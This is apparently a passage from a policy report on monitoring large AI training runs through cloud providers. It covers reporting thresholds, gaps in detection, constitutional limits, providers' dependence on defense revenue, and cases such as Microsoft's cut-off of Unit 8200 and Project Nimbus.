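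The revoked American order went further in one respect by also requiring hardware owners to report any cluster that had fast enough connections between its machines and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, so the rule would have missed the 32,500-chip cluster, even though that cluster could complete a reportable run in three months.

No law in force in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom appears to require a compute provider to report a customer's training run because of its size. All three rely on figures that developers report themselves, and Ansari found no independent technical check on those figures in any of them. In Europe, nobody routinely compares a developer's notice with its cloud bill to see whether it understated its compute. California and New York have also passed AI laws, but *Position* (Goemans, Altman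 and colleagues, 2026) counts them among the rules that focus on frontier developers.

Bills in Congress mostly continue this pattern. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require audits and incident reports from large AI developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). A November bill does address AI data centers directly and would require those above 50 megawatts to report annually to the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, 50 megawatts would power about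 33,000 chips, close to the size of the cluster in the calculation above. But the reports would cover the data centers' environmental footprint, not what the chips were training.

### From an alarm to a report

No such chain exists yet, so a designer has to work from proposals. The Commerce Department's stalled draft rule of January 2024 gives the most concrete description of what a report would contain. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) explains that a provider would have told the department about the training run and passed on the customer's identifying details. The provider would have had to report when it knew that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with malicious hacking. But the draft didn't explain how to determine what a model could do, and a provider that learned little about its customers would have had little to report.

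A trigger based on size is simpler. Egan and Heim suggested that providers track chip-hours as they accumulate and set warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold. With a warning at half of 10²⁶ FLOP, the provider would notice the 32,500-chip run on day 45, while there was still time to ask about it. Heim and colleagues also proposed that customers declare what they are running so that the provider can investigate mismatches. To protect privacy, they suggested that the provider could report only reasonable suspicions of a violation. The government would then receive less customer information, but the reports would depend on the provider's judgment.

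The customer will often learn that something is wrong before the government does. Heim and colleagues compare the provider to a bank that asks a client to explain an odd transaction. Asking clears up many false alarms with little effort, but it also warns a customer who has something to hide. The provider could avoid part of this problem by requiring the developer to prove, before it gets access to the chips, that it has notified the government.

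A provider can stop a run under its own terms of service, but it is less clear whether a government can order it to. Heim and colleagues found that the 2023 order gave the government no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later, and that existing powers did not cover domestic developers. They wanted legislation to define when a stop is justified and set up an appeals process. A Senate draft from September 2026 would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but blocking a finished model is different from stopping its training.

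Short of falsifying records, a provider can favor a customer only where its staff have something to decide:

| Step | What the records settle | What staff decide |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Chips and hours | Which accounts belong to the same customer |
| Estimating FLOP | Chip-hours used | Peak speed and utilization, unless a rule fixes them |
| Recognizing training | The probability that the work is training | How high it must be to raise an alarm |
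| Questioning the customer | Whether a declaration exists | Whether to ask, how long to wait, whether the answer is good enough |
| Reporting | Whether the estimate exceeds the threshold | Whether a suspicion is reasonable |
| Stopping | Whether the customer is still using the chips | Whether to slow the run, suspend it or let it continue |

Suppose a cloud provider's customer is building a model for the Pentagon, and the reporting threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. If an engineer assumes 25 percent utilization instead of 40 percent, the estimate is about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and no report is due. If the estimate does exceed the threshold, an account manager can give the customer two more weeks to explain, and a lawyer can find the explanation plausible. Each decision is defensible by itself, so to detect favoritism an auditor would have to compare them with how the provider treated similar customers without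 defense work.

### Runs that escape the count

A developer that trains in its own data centers has no outside provider to report it. Heim and colleagues note that such a developer, or a provider closely tied to one, has unusually strong reasons to file false reports, and they suggest direct inspections and whistleblower protections. An independent power meter would be most useful here because it doesn't depend on the company's own records.

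Heim and colleagues argue that it is difficult to split the largest training runs among providers so that each provider's share falls below the threshold. If the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to involve more than ten providers, and few companies have enough chips. Their argument is weaker just above the threshold, where a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs only two. They recommend that providers record the rate at which a customer uses compute as well as the total, because a very high rate is suspicious even if the customer soon leaves. Providers would still have to share information to calculate a run's total compute, which raises confidentiality and competition-law problems.

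The third gap, which is growing, is compute used after training. A developer can make a trained model more capable by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the European threshold, the revoked American one and the British approach, and finds that all three ignore this compute. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ with enough computation afterwards, which would put the training run below both the European and American thresholds. A provider can see heavy inference on its machines, but it looks like ordinary use of a model.

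Defense customers can also add capability by combining a model with things its developer never had, such as classified data or military hardware. Goemans and colleagues call these improvements "asset gain" and say their size is very hard to estimate. A chip-hour count would not reveal them, so a modest training run for a military customer may deserve more attention than its size suggests. Goemans and colleagues still want to keep rules aimed at the model itself, and add others for the systems, companies and clouds around it.

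### The constitutional objection

Monitoring customers for the government also raises a civil liberties problem, which Lu examines under American law. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, but it restrains only the state. A private company may look at material that the police would need a warrant to examine, and may pass on what it finds. But if the company searches as an agent of the government, the Fourth Amendment applies to it too.

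The Supreme Court has set no clear test for when a company conducting a search becomes a government agent, and the lower courts differ. Several ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government or serve its own ends. Others treat the company as an agent if it performed a public function, if the government compelled the search, or if the two worked together. Most of the relevant cases concern images of child sexual abuse, which online companies must report when they find them but need not look for. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned files for such images, because no law required the scanning. In another case, Facebook only had to state that it had its own business purpose to avoid being treated as an agent.

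Lu concludes from this reasoning that the 2024 draft rule would not have turned providers into government agents, since it required them to report only what they knew. A duty to inspect training data would carry more risk of doing so. The large providers promise not to look at customer data and do not publicly admit to examining the models that customers train, so they could hardly claim that they had wanted to inspect the data anyway.

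Even when a cloud provider acts as the government's agent, its monitoring is unconstitutional only if the customer has a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information. Courts have long held that people lose this expectation for many records they hand to a business. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied the principle to the telephone numbers a person dials. Lu expects courts to treat chip-hours and usage logs the same way, but to protect encrypted training data. The second prediction is less certain because the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether encryption creates a right to privacy, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that it does not.

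Lu also sees a free speech problem under the First Amendment. The government can usually make companies disclose plain facts, such as how many chips a customer used, if the burden is reasonable. Requiring a provider to judge whether a model could be used maliciously is harder to defend because that judgment is an opinion. Lu argues that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would probably be unconstitutional, although courts disagree about when computer code counts as speech.

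Lu therefore recommends limiting reports to usage figures and basic customer details, which suits the methods described above. Lu concedes that the easiest figures to collect may be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

The law also complicates any attempt to reduce the provider's discretion. If a rule covers only what a provider knows, the provider can decide how closely to look, and it may scrutinize a valuable defense customer less. A duty to calculate and report chip-hours would remove that choice at little constitutional risk. Automatic alarms carry more risk if investigators then want to see the customer's data. Two federal appeals courts have held that the government violated the Constitution when it opened files that a company's software had flagged but no employee had viewed, and two others have disagreed. Human review before the report may help the government's case in court,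 but it also gives the provider another chance to avoid reporting a favored customer.

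## Measuring a provider's defense and intelligence business

The money at stake partly determines how strongly a provider is tempted to favor a defense customer. Outsiders can estimate the amount from contract notices and company accounts, but headlines are a poor guide because they usually give the most the government could spend under a contract.

### From a ceiling to yearly revenue

Under most of these contracts, the government agrees on terms with a supplier and sets a maximum, called the ceiling, without promising to spend it. Military offices then place orders. Suppose the Army places a five-year order worth up to $90 million. It might obligate, or legally commit, $15 million for the first year. The provider might then bill $12 million for what the Army used that year, and only that $12 million is the provider's revenue for the year.

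The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) began in December 2022 with a ceiling of $9 billion for each of the four companies, and the Pentagon obligated no money at signing, according to CRN's *AWS, Google, Microsoft, Oracle Winners In Pentagon JWCC Contract*. Perez, a reporter at the news site MeriTalk, describes JWCC as a single $9 billion contract with several suppliers, so adding the four ceilings to get $36 billion would count the same money four times.

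Orders grew slowly at first, totaling $621 million after 15 months (Fierce Network, *Pentagon's JWCC task orders top half a billion dollars*) and just under $1 billion by August 2024 (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon awards nearly $1B in JWCC task orders*, 2024). The total then rose to $2.7 billion by spring 2025 (MeriTalk, 2025). The latest total, from Perez, is more than $3.9 billion "as of the last fiscal year", which appears to mean the year that ended in September 2025.

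Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) gives a much lower figure, using contract data from the firm GovTribe. By September 2026 the Pentagon had obligated about $1 billion under JWCC: $564 million to Amazon, $291 million to Microsoft and the remaining 17 percent to Google and Oracle. Most of the gap probably comes from how the Pentagon counts orders. It described the early $621 million as a "total lifecycle amount", which includes money it may not commit for years.

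Secrecy may explain some of the rest. George Lamb, a Pentagon cloud official, told a conference in 2025 that about 50 percent of the orders were for unclassified work, 30 percent for classified and 10 percent for top-secret. (The shares add up to only 90 percent.) If the public data covered only the unclassified half, the true obligations would be about $2 billion.

### The main contracts

Amazon's contracts show how much of such an account an outsider can fill in.

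| Contract | Ceiling | Known spending on Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| JWCC, shared with three companies | $9 billion | $564 million obligated by September 2026 |
| CIA's Commercial Cloud Enterprise, shared with four companies | Tens of billions over 15 years, by the CIA's early estimate | Secret |
| NSA's WildandStormy | $10 billion | Secret |
| Homeland Security's Cumulus | $2.56 billion | No figure yet |

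The CIA awarded its contract in 2020 to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM, which compete for individual orders. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, chose Amazon alone in 2021. Microsoft protested, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews disputes over federal contracts, told the NSA to reevaluate the bids. The NSA chose Amazon again in 2022.

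Whether the Department of Homeland Security's Cumulus cloud contracts count as defense business depends on the definition of defense. *AWS Lands Potential $2.6B DHS Cumulus Cloud Acquisition Contract* (Edwards, 2026) reported the award to Amazon in June, and *Oracle Books Potential $568M DHS Cumulus Cloud Contract* (Edwards, 2026) reported a smaller one to Oracle in August. The department is not part of the military, but it runs border enforcement and the Coast Guard, and it could press a provider for favors as the Pentagon could. It makes sense to list such contracts separately so that readers can include or exclude them.

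The table leaves out other business because it is hard to find. Lamb said he could see what went through JWCC but there was "a lot more out there", since the Air Force and others had their own cloud arrangements. Agencies also buy through resellers, and searching contract records for the provider's name will miss those sales. A full account would also include foreign military customers, such as those covered by Israel's Project Nimbus contract with Amazon and Google.

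Software deals can make a provider's defense business look bigger than it is. In July 2026 Oracle won a Pentagon contract worth up to $6.99 billion over ten years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle wins Pentagon software deal worth up to $7bn*). The first five years are worth $3.31 billion, and the Pentagon obligated none of it at signing. The deal combines licenses that the military services had been buying separately, so much of the money replaces earlier sales. The Pentagon expects to save $441 million over the ten years (Collins, 2026, *Oracle awarded 10-year $7 billion Pentagon deal*). A $9.69 billion deal with Dell for Microsoft licenses in May had the same purpose.

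In 2026 the Pentagon also made agreements with several companies, including SpaceX and Google, to run AI on its classified networks. An account of a provider's defense business should include such agreements even if they have no published price, but only as a sign of future business, because they add no revenue until someone places an order.

The successor to JWCC has a ceiling of $21.6 billion over ten years, with a five-year base period and a five-year option. Only US-based hyperscale providers can bid, several can win a place, and the work ranges from unclassified to top secret (Edwards, 2026, *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*). Bids were due on October 6, 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced any winners by early December, so for now the four companies are suppliers under JWCC and probably applicants for its successor.

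### Less than one percent

To calculate the share, the defense orders for a year have to be divided by the four companies' cloud revenue for a year.

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), took in $35.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Amazon (2026). Amazon reported $37.6 billion for the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, AWS revenue reached an annual rate of $169 billion, or about $42 billion for the quarter. *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years* (Bishop, 2026) gives $46 billion for the third. The four quarters add up to about $161 billion.

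Google Cloud's revenue over the same period was about $93 billion. Its quarterly revenue was $17.7 billion (Neowin, *Alphabet hits $400B annual revenue milestone as Google Cloud surges 48%*), then $20 billion (Capital Brief, *Alphabet shares surge as Google Cloud delivers record revenue growth*), $24.8 billion (StorageNewsletter, *Alphabet*, 2026) and $30.7 billion (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026).

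Microsoft's cloud revenue depends on what counts as cloud. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* gives $214.4 billion for the year to June 2026, but that includes online office software and part of LinkedIn. Microsoft told investors that Azure, which rents out computers, brought in just over $100 billion. The Azure figure is the better one to use here, and it also makes the defense share look larger. Oracle (2026) reported $34 billion of cloud revenue for the year to May.

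Together that makes about $389 billion a year.

| Measure of yearly defense business | Amount per year | Share of $389 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average JWCC obligations, December 2022 to September 2026 | $0.27 billion | 0.07% |
| Average JWCC orders, December 2022 to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | 0.4% |
| JWCC orders at their fastest pace, August 2024 to September 2025 | $2.5 billion | 0.6% |
| Successor's whole ceiling, spread over ten years | $2.2 billion | 0.6% |

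The order figures are about a year older than the revenue figures. The four companies' cloud revenue a year earlier was about $275 billion, which raises the 0.6 percent in the third row to 0.9 percent. With either year's revenue, the Pentagon's main cloud contract brings the four companies less than 1 percent of their cloud revenue.

A hyperscaler could easily afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. AWS added more revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026 than the Pentagon had ordered from all four companies in the first two years of JWCC. This weakens the simplest form of the worry, that a hyperscaler would ignore a dangerous training run because it needed the Pentagon's money.

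The secret contracts could raise the share, but probably not by much. A deliberately high estimate for Amazon would include:

- 55 percent of JWCC orders at their fastest pace, or $1.4 billion a year
- the NSA's whole ceiling spread over ten years, or $1 billion
- half of a $30 billion CIA contract spread over 15 years, or $1 billion
- the whole Homeland Security ceiling spread over five years, or $0.5 billion

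That comes to $3.9 billion, or 2.4 percent of AWS revenue. The CIA figure is a guess, but the US government's published intelligence budget, which totaled about $106 billion in fiscal 2024, limits how wrong it can be. For secret work to make up 10 percent of AWS revenue, Amazon would have to receive $16 billion a year, or 15 percent of a budget that also pays for satellites and salaries.

Oracle depends somewhat more on defense, though the share is still small. The base period of its software deal averages $660 million a year, about 1 percent of the company's $67.4 billion in total revenue, and its cloud orders add to that.

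The result would be different for SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI and its large data centers since February 2026. In April 2025 the US Space Force expected to pay SpaceX $5.9 billion for 28 launches ordered over five years. That is about $1.2 billion a year, or 8 percent of the $15.5 billion in revenue that Elon Musk forecast for 2025. It doesn't include SpaceX's work on spy satellites. These payments are for rockets rather than computing, but they create the same conflict of interest. If SpaceX became a gatekeeper for other developers' training runs, it would have much more to lose from angering the Pentagon than Amazon would.

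### Dependence that revenue does not show

A company's total revenue matters most to its chief executive and shareholders, but the person who decides how long a defense customer may take to explain a suspicious run probably works much further down. All four hyperscalers have sales teams for government customers, and those teams depend on federal contracts. Suppose a provider earns $100 billion a year, $1 billion of it through its federal unit, and a $200 million contract comes up for renewal. Losing the contract would reduce the company's revenue by 0.2 percent but the unit's by 20 percent, and the unit's managers might lose their bonuses. A low company-wide share therefore does not rule out pressure to be lenient if the federal unit has a say in the compliance decision. To assess that pressure, an investigator would need internal documents on bonuses and on who can overrule the compliance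 staff, which providers do not normally publish.

People also move between the companies and the government. Such moves led to a long dispute over the Pentagon's first attempt at a large cloud contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI). Oracle complained in 2018 that the Pentagon had failed to deal properly with conflicts of interest, but GAO rejected the protest in *Oracle America, Inc* (2018). One of the officials had worked for Amazon, joined the Pentagon, helped with early work on JEDI and gone back to Amazon. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2020 that he had lied about his dealings with the company, but that his part in the project had not given Amazon an advantage.

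In this case, one employee's move did not decide a $10 billion contract, even with serious misconduct, but establishing that took a protest, a lawsuit and an internal investigation. A compute regulator would face the same problem more often, since few people outside the hyperscalers know how to read the usage records of a very large data center. Existing rules would help only partly. Federal law bars officials who handled a contract above $10 million from taking pay from the winner for a year, but the ban would not cover a regulator who reviews training runs and never awards contracts.

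Security clearances give the government a different kind of leverage. A company needs a facility clearance to do classified work, and its employees need personal ones. If the government suspended the facility clearance, the company could lose several classified contracts at once and be shut out of future ones. Officials have to follow procedures to suspend a clearance, and I know of no evidence that they have used one to influence how a provider treats another customer.

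The threat may still matter to a company that has spent years getting its staff cleared.

The government can also help or hurt a provider outside cloud contracts. Hyperscalers need export licenses to put advanced chips in some foreign data centers. They need permits for new sites and power lines, and a July 2025 executive order directed the Pentagon to look for military land it could lease to data center developers. The largest hyperscalers also face antitrust cases. A favorable decision in any of these areas could be worth more than JWCC.

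Defense business did not protect Google or Amazon from antitrust suits, however. The Justice Department brought its second antitrust case against Google in January 2023, seven weeks after the company won its place on JWCC, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon that September. Giving up defense work would not free a provider from government pressure either, because it would still need permits and export licenses.

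A provider's beliefs about officials' motives may matter as much as what the officials do. When the Pentagon awarded JEDI to Microsoft in 2019, Amazon sued, alleging that President Trump had pushed the Pentagon to reject Amazon's bid because he disliked its founder, Jeff Bezos. The inspector general could not determine whether the White House had influenced the award, because Pentagon lawyers kept witnesses from answering some questions. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021 and replaced it with JWCC. A company that thinks it lost a $10 billion contract for political reasons might be quick to do what an official asks, even if the official has made no threat.

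### The government's dependence on its suppliers

The Pentagon would have more trouble replacing a hyperscaler than the hyperscaler would have replacing the Pentagon as a customer. Secret data has to stay in a classified region, a set of data centers cut off from the public cloud and reserved for such work. The provider must build the region, staff it with cleared employees and get the government's approval for each service. Amazon opened the first one for the CIA in 2014. When the Pentagon announced JWCC, its chief information officer, John Sherman, said that none of the department's other clouds worked at all three security levels across the whole organization (Lopez, 2022, *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*).

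Having four suppliers helps less than it seems to, because moving software between them takes a lot of work. A military office that has built its software on Amazon's databases and security tools can move to Microsoft only after copying the data, rewriting the parts that rely on Amazon's own services, testing the result and getting it approved again for secret use. If a regulator shut down the provider with 55 percent of JWCC obligations, the military would have to move many systems at once.

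The Pentagon has taken some steps to reduce the problem. In June 2026 the Navy placed orders with all four companies, partly to reduce "single point dependencies", according to a Navy announcement on the military news service DVIDS. The successor contract requires providers to let the government move data and applications out in standard formats. The Pentagon also runs its own cloud, Stratus, and Perez reports that the agency that runs it has ten data centers and is expanding the service abroad. These steps give the government alternatives in an emergency, but moving a system involves more than moving its data.

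A regulator could also limit the disruption by choosing penalties that would leave the classified regions running, such as a fine or a ban on accepting new commercial customers for very large training runs. The government's dependence on a provider is a much better excuse for not shutting it down completely than for not fining it.

New suppliers would give the government more choice. Washington Technology reports that the Pentagon plans a companion contract for software and for infrastructure from companies smaller than the hyperscalers, with a final call for bids expected in early 2027 and awards in the third quarter. The official notice, reproduced in GovernmentContracts.us' *JWCC Draft Performance Work Statement (PWS)*, describes the whole program as "not limited to the current hyperscalers". CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, set up a unit for federal customers in 2025.

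But a smaller provider would depend more on the military's money. An $80 million yearly order is trivial for Amazon but would be a fifth of revenue for a company that takes in $400 million. If the Pentagon spread its work over more companies, each would be easier to punish, and some would have a much stronger reason to please it. A scheme that covers small providers should therefore collect each one's defense share, since theirs can't be inferred from the hyperscalers' figure of less than 1 percent.

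## Enforcing rules against a military or intelligence customer

AI rules may not apply when the customer is an army or a spy agency. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defense or national security purposes. Both ministries and private contractors can rely on this exemption, but the act still covers a system that a company sells to both an army and hospitals.

The exemption covers AI systems, meaning finished products, while the duty to notify the AI Office of training above 10²⁵ FLOP concerns general-purpose models. No sentence therefore clearly excuses a developer from notifying the office when it trains such a model for a European army. The developer's government would probably invoke another clause, which leaves national security to the member states. The duty would not apply to the hypothetical ten-thousand-chip run anyway, because it covers only models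 that reach the European market, and a model built only for the Pentagon would never reach it.

American presidents have drawn a similar line around "national security systems". Federal law defines these as computer systems that handle classified information or serve intelligence work, military command or weapons, whether an agency or its contractor runs them. The White House budget office excluded them from its 2024 and 2025 rules on federal agencies' use of AI. Executive Order 14110 dealt with them separately, which led to an October 2024 memorandum from President Biden under which the agencies mostly supervise themselves. The order also required companies to report large training runs, apparently with no exception for models built for the military. An agency that trained a model with its own staff on rented chips would presumably not have had to report it, because the requirement applied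 to companies.

A rule can exempt a military's use of a model and still count the training run. A government has reasons to keep a civilian regulator away from decisions about weapons, but those reasons don't justify hiding from the regulator that someone performed 10²⁶ FLOP. The better argument for silence is that an adversary can learn something about what the military can do from the size of a run, but this supports a confidential report more than no report.

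### What a provider can see in a classified region

A provider bills even its secret customers, so someone who works there knows how many chips each one used and for how long. That employee has a security clearance and probably works in the provider's federal unit. The agency decides which facts about its work are classified, and the amount of compute may be one of them. If so, the employee can't give the figure to the company's ordinary compliance staff, or to a regulator whose officials have no clearance, without risking the loss of their own clearance and possibly prosecution. A reporting duty would have no effect inside a classified cloud region unless the law named someone who may receive the reports.

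Classified cloud regions may soon be large enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP within weeks. Amazon announced in November 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI capacity for US agencies, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its top-secret, secret and unclassified government regions. That could power about 870,000 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each. Amazon did not say how much of the capacity would be classified. If a tenth were, it could power 87,000 H100s, which would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks at 40 percent utilization.

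A regulator might learn the size of a classified cluster without seeing inside, because the power company knows how much electricity the site draws and the chip maker knows how many chips it shipped. Those records would not show whether the chips were training one model or answering analysts' questions. A power meter precise enough to tell the difference would also show when the agency was training, and the agency could object to the meter for that reason.

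### Microsoft and Unit 8200

No provider is publicly known to have enforced a training rule against a defense customer. The closest case is from 2025, when Microsoft cut off some services to Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. Microsoft was enforcing its own ban on using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

The Guardian and two Israeli outlets uncovered the story in a joint investigation. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won support for a separate area inside Azure. The unit's own servers could store the phone calls of tens of thousands of suspects, while Azure let it store those of millions of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit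 had used the archive to plan airstrikes. According to leaked documents, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, or about 200 million hours of audio, but the documents don't show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended the meeting for ten minutes, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, which seems inconsistent with what Microsoft later found.

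In 2023 Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, a small sum by its standards. Even $500 million would average $100 million a year, about 0.1 percent of Azure's revenue in the year to June 2026. The executives in charge of the account may still have considered it important, since internal documents called the relationship "an incredibly powerful brand moment" for Azure.

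#### Two reviews

Microsoft had already reviewed its Israeli military business once, after the Associated Press reported on it in February 2025 and while employees were protesting against it. The company carried out an internal review, hired an outside firm and interviewed dozens of employees. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had found no evidence that the Israeli defense ministry had broken the terms of service. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on other providers' clouds.

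The Guardian published its investigation on August 6. Nine days later Microsoft opened a second review under the law firm Covington & Burling, and on September 25 it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that nobody had opened the customer's files. The reviewers had examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

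Many of those records must have existed in May. The first review had access to the company's documents and staff but missed a pattern that the second found in about six weeks, after journalists had described what to look for. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that some of the newspaper's sources knew things that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy promises. Neither that message nor the final summary mentions an alert from Microsoft's own monitoring.

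A provider counting chip-hours would have an easier job, because it can estimate a training run's size from the bill. A provider can tell from storage bills that a customer keeps a great deal of data in the Netherlands, but not that the data consists of intercepted calls. At Microsoft, nobody compared the usage records with what the customer was supposed to be doing, and a provider could just as easily neglect to do so for a training run.

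#### What the customer lost

The cut-off was narrow. Unit 8200 lost large-scale data processing and AI analysis tools, according to the Israeli newspaper Israel Hayom (2025), but Microsoft remained a key supplier to the military. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, still lists software, professional services, Azure and AI services, including translation, among the company's sales to the ministry. A narrow cut-off is a defensible response to one violation, since a provider whose only option was to end all services would probably not act.

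The cut-off also came late. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and intelligence sources said it planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Israeli military officials told the local press that the unit had backed everything up and that the cut-off had not harmed operations. The officials had good reason to play down any harm, but the timing makes their claim plausible.

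Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been legitimate, as any fair procedure would, but a customer can use the weeks this takes to leave. A developer whose training run comes under suspicion could likewise copy out the partly trained model and continue elsewhere, if another provider had enough free chips. Suspending the run while the customer explains would prevent this, though few providers would be eager to suspend an intelligence agency's run based on a newspaper article.

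#### Who made Microsoft act

Staff and investors had been pressing the company for months. An employee interrupted Nadella's speech in May 2025, and in July 60 investors who together held $80 million in shares asked Microsoft to review how it deals with customers who misuse its AI tools. Neither had led Microsoft to cut off service by the time the Guardian's article appeared. Later in August, while the second review was under way, protesters from the employee campaign No Azure for Apartheid occupied Smith's office, which led to arrests and firings, according to ComplexDiscovery.

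*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the British Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), concludes that outside journalism and the legal review triggered the decision, not criticism or whistleblowing by staff. That distinction is too sharp, because the reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Insiders therefore supplied much of the evidence, but to a newspaper rather than to the compliance department.

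In December 2025, after the cut-off, more than 26 percent of Microsoft's shareholder vote went to a proposal asking the company to assess how well it prevents customers from misusing its AI and cloud products, GeekWire reported. The board had recommended voting against it. An investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League had also opposed the proposal, describing it as part of a campaign to boycott Israel. Investors drafted another proposal for 2026, published by the investor group IPJC (2026), which cites the failed first review as a sign that Microsoft may be unable to identify other serious violations.

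#### Employees with two loyalties

Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 with its findings unchanged. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported that senior people at Microsoft had worried that some employees in Israel had not been open with headquarters about what they knew. Sources familiar with the inquiry said it had examined how some of these employees felt torn between their duties to the company and their support for the military after the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were reservists.

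One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that Microsoft's local executives were not supposed to know exactly what the unit was storing, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". If that is right, those executives could guess what the unit was storing even though Microsoft said it did not know. This conflict of interest had little to do with revenue or bonuses, so measuring only a provider's defense sales would not have revealed it.

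Microsoft promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, periodic checks on sensitive projects, an anonymous channel for staff concerns and changes to how it manages security clearances in some countries. The clearance changes address a real problem, because an employee with a foreign clearance may have a legal duty to keep secrets from their employer. But Microsoft did not explain what those changes would be, and it did not mention in its summary that the head of its Israeli business had just left. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that the public should not have to infer a connection between the departure and the inquiry. EFF had joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish the full findings.

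### Project Nimbus and the right to suspend

Microsoft could at least enforce its ordinary terms of service. Google and Amazon may have given up that option in Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion contract under which they have provided cloud services to the Israeli government, including its military, since 2021.

In October 2025 the Guardian and its Israeli partners reported that the Nimbus contract forbids Google and Amazon to suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if Israel's use breaks their terms of service. A company that did so would face financial penalties and a lawsuit. Israeli officials reportedly wanted the clause because they feared that the companies would give in to pressure from employees or shareholders. Microsoft had also bid for the contract, and sources told the reporters that its refusal to accept some of Israel's demands had hurt its chances. If so, the government chose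 its suppliers partly for their willingness to give up enforcing their own terms. A provider that insisted on its right to stop a suspicious training run could lose business in the same way.

The same investigation described a signal that Google and Amazon would use to alert Israel to secret foreign data requests. If a foreign court ordered either company to hand over Israeli data and forbade it to tell anyone, the company would pay the Israeli government a sum in shekels based on the telephone code of the court's country, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). If the order barred the company from revealing even the country, it would pay 100,000 shekels to signal only that an order existed.

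Google rejected the idea that it would evade its legal obligations in the United States or elsewhere, and Amazon said it had no process for getting around its confidentiality duties. Israel's finance ministry denied forcing companies to break the law. Neither company answered when reporters asked whether it had ever used the code, so the public evidence concerns only what the contract required.

Before Google signed the Project Nimbus contract, its lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants warned that Israel might use its cloud services in human rights violations, according to a New York Times report carried by the Deccan Herald. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes an internal report that concluded Google would not be able to fully monitor Israel's use of its software or prevent harm to Palestinians. The contract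 could also require Google to obstruct other countries' criminal investigations into that use.

According to passages from The Intercept, the deal created a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive government information that Google itself was not allowed to have. Google thus agreed in writing to roughly the situation that reportedly worried senior people at Microsoft, where some employees know more about the customer than people at headquarters do.

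Google has repeatedly told the public that its general cloud terms apply to Nimbus. But citing contract documents and an internal email, The Intercept (2024) reported that the deal runs under an "adjusted" policy that Google and the Israeli government wrote together. The differences between the two versions are unknown and could be trivial, but outsiders can't tell which of Google's published terms bind this customer.

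### Google, Project Maven and the weapons pledge

Google once had a reputation for refusing military work. In 2017 it began helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify people and objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in the spring of 2018, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year. It then published principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. That October it also withdrew from the competition for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles.

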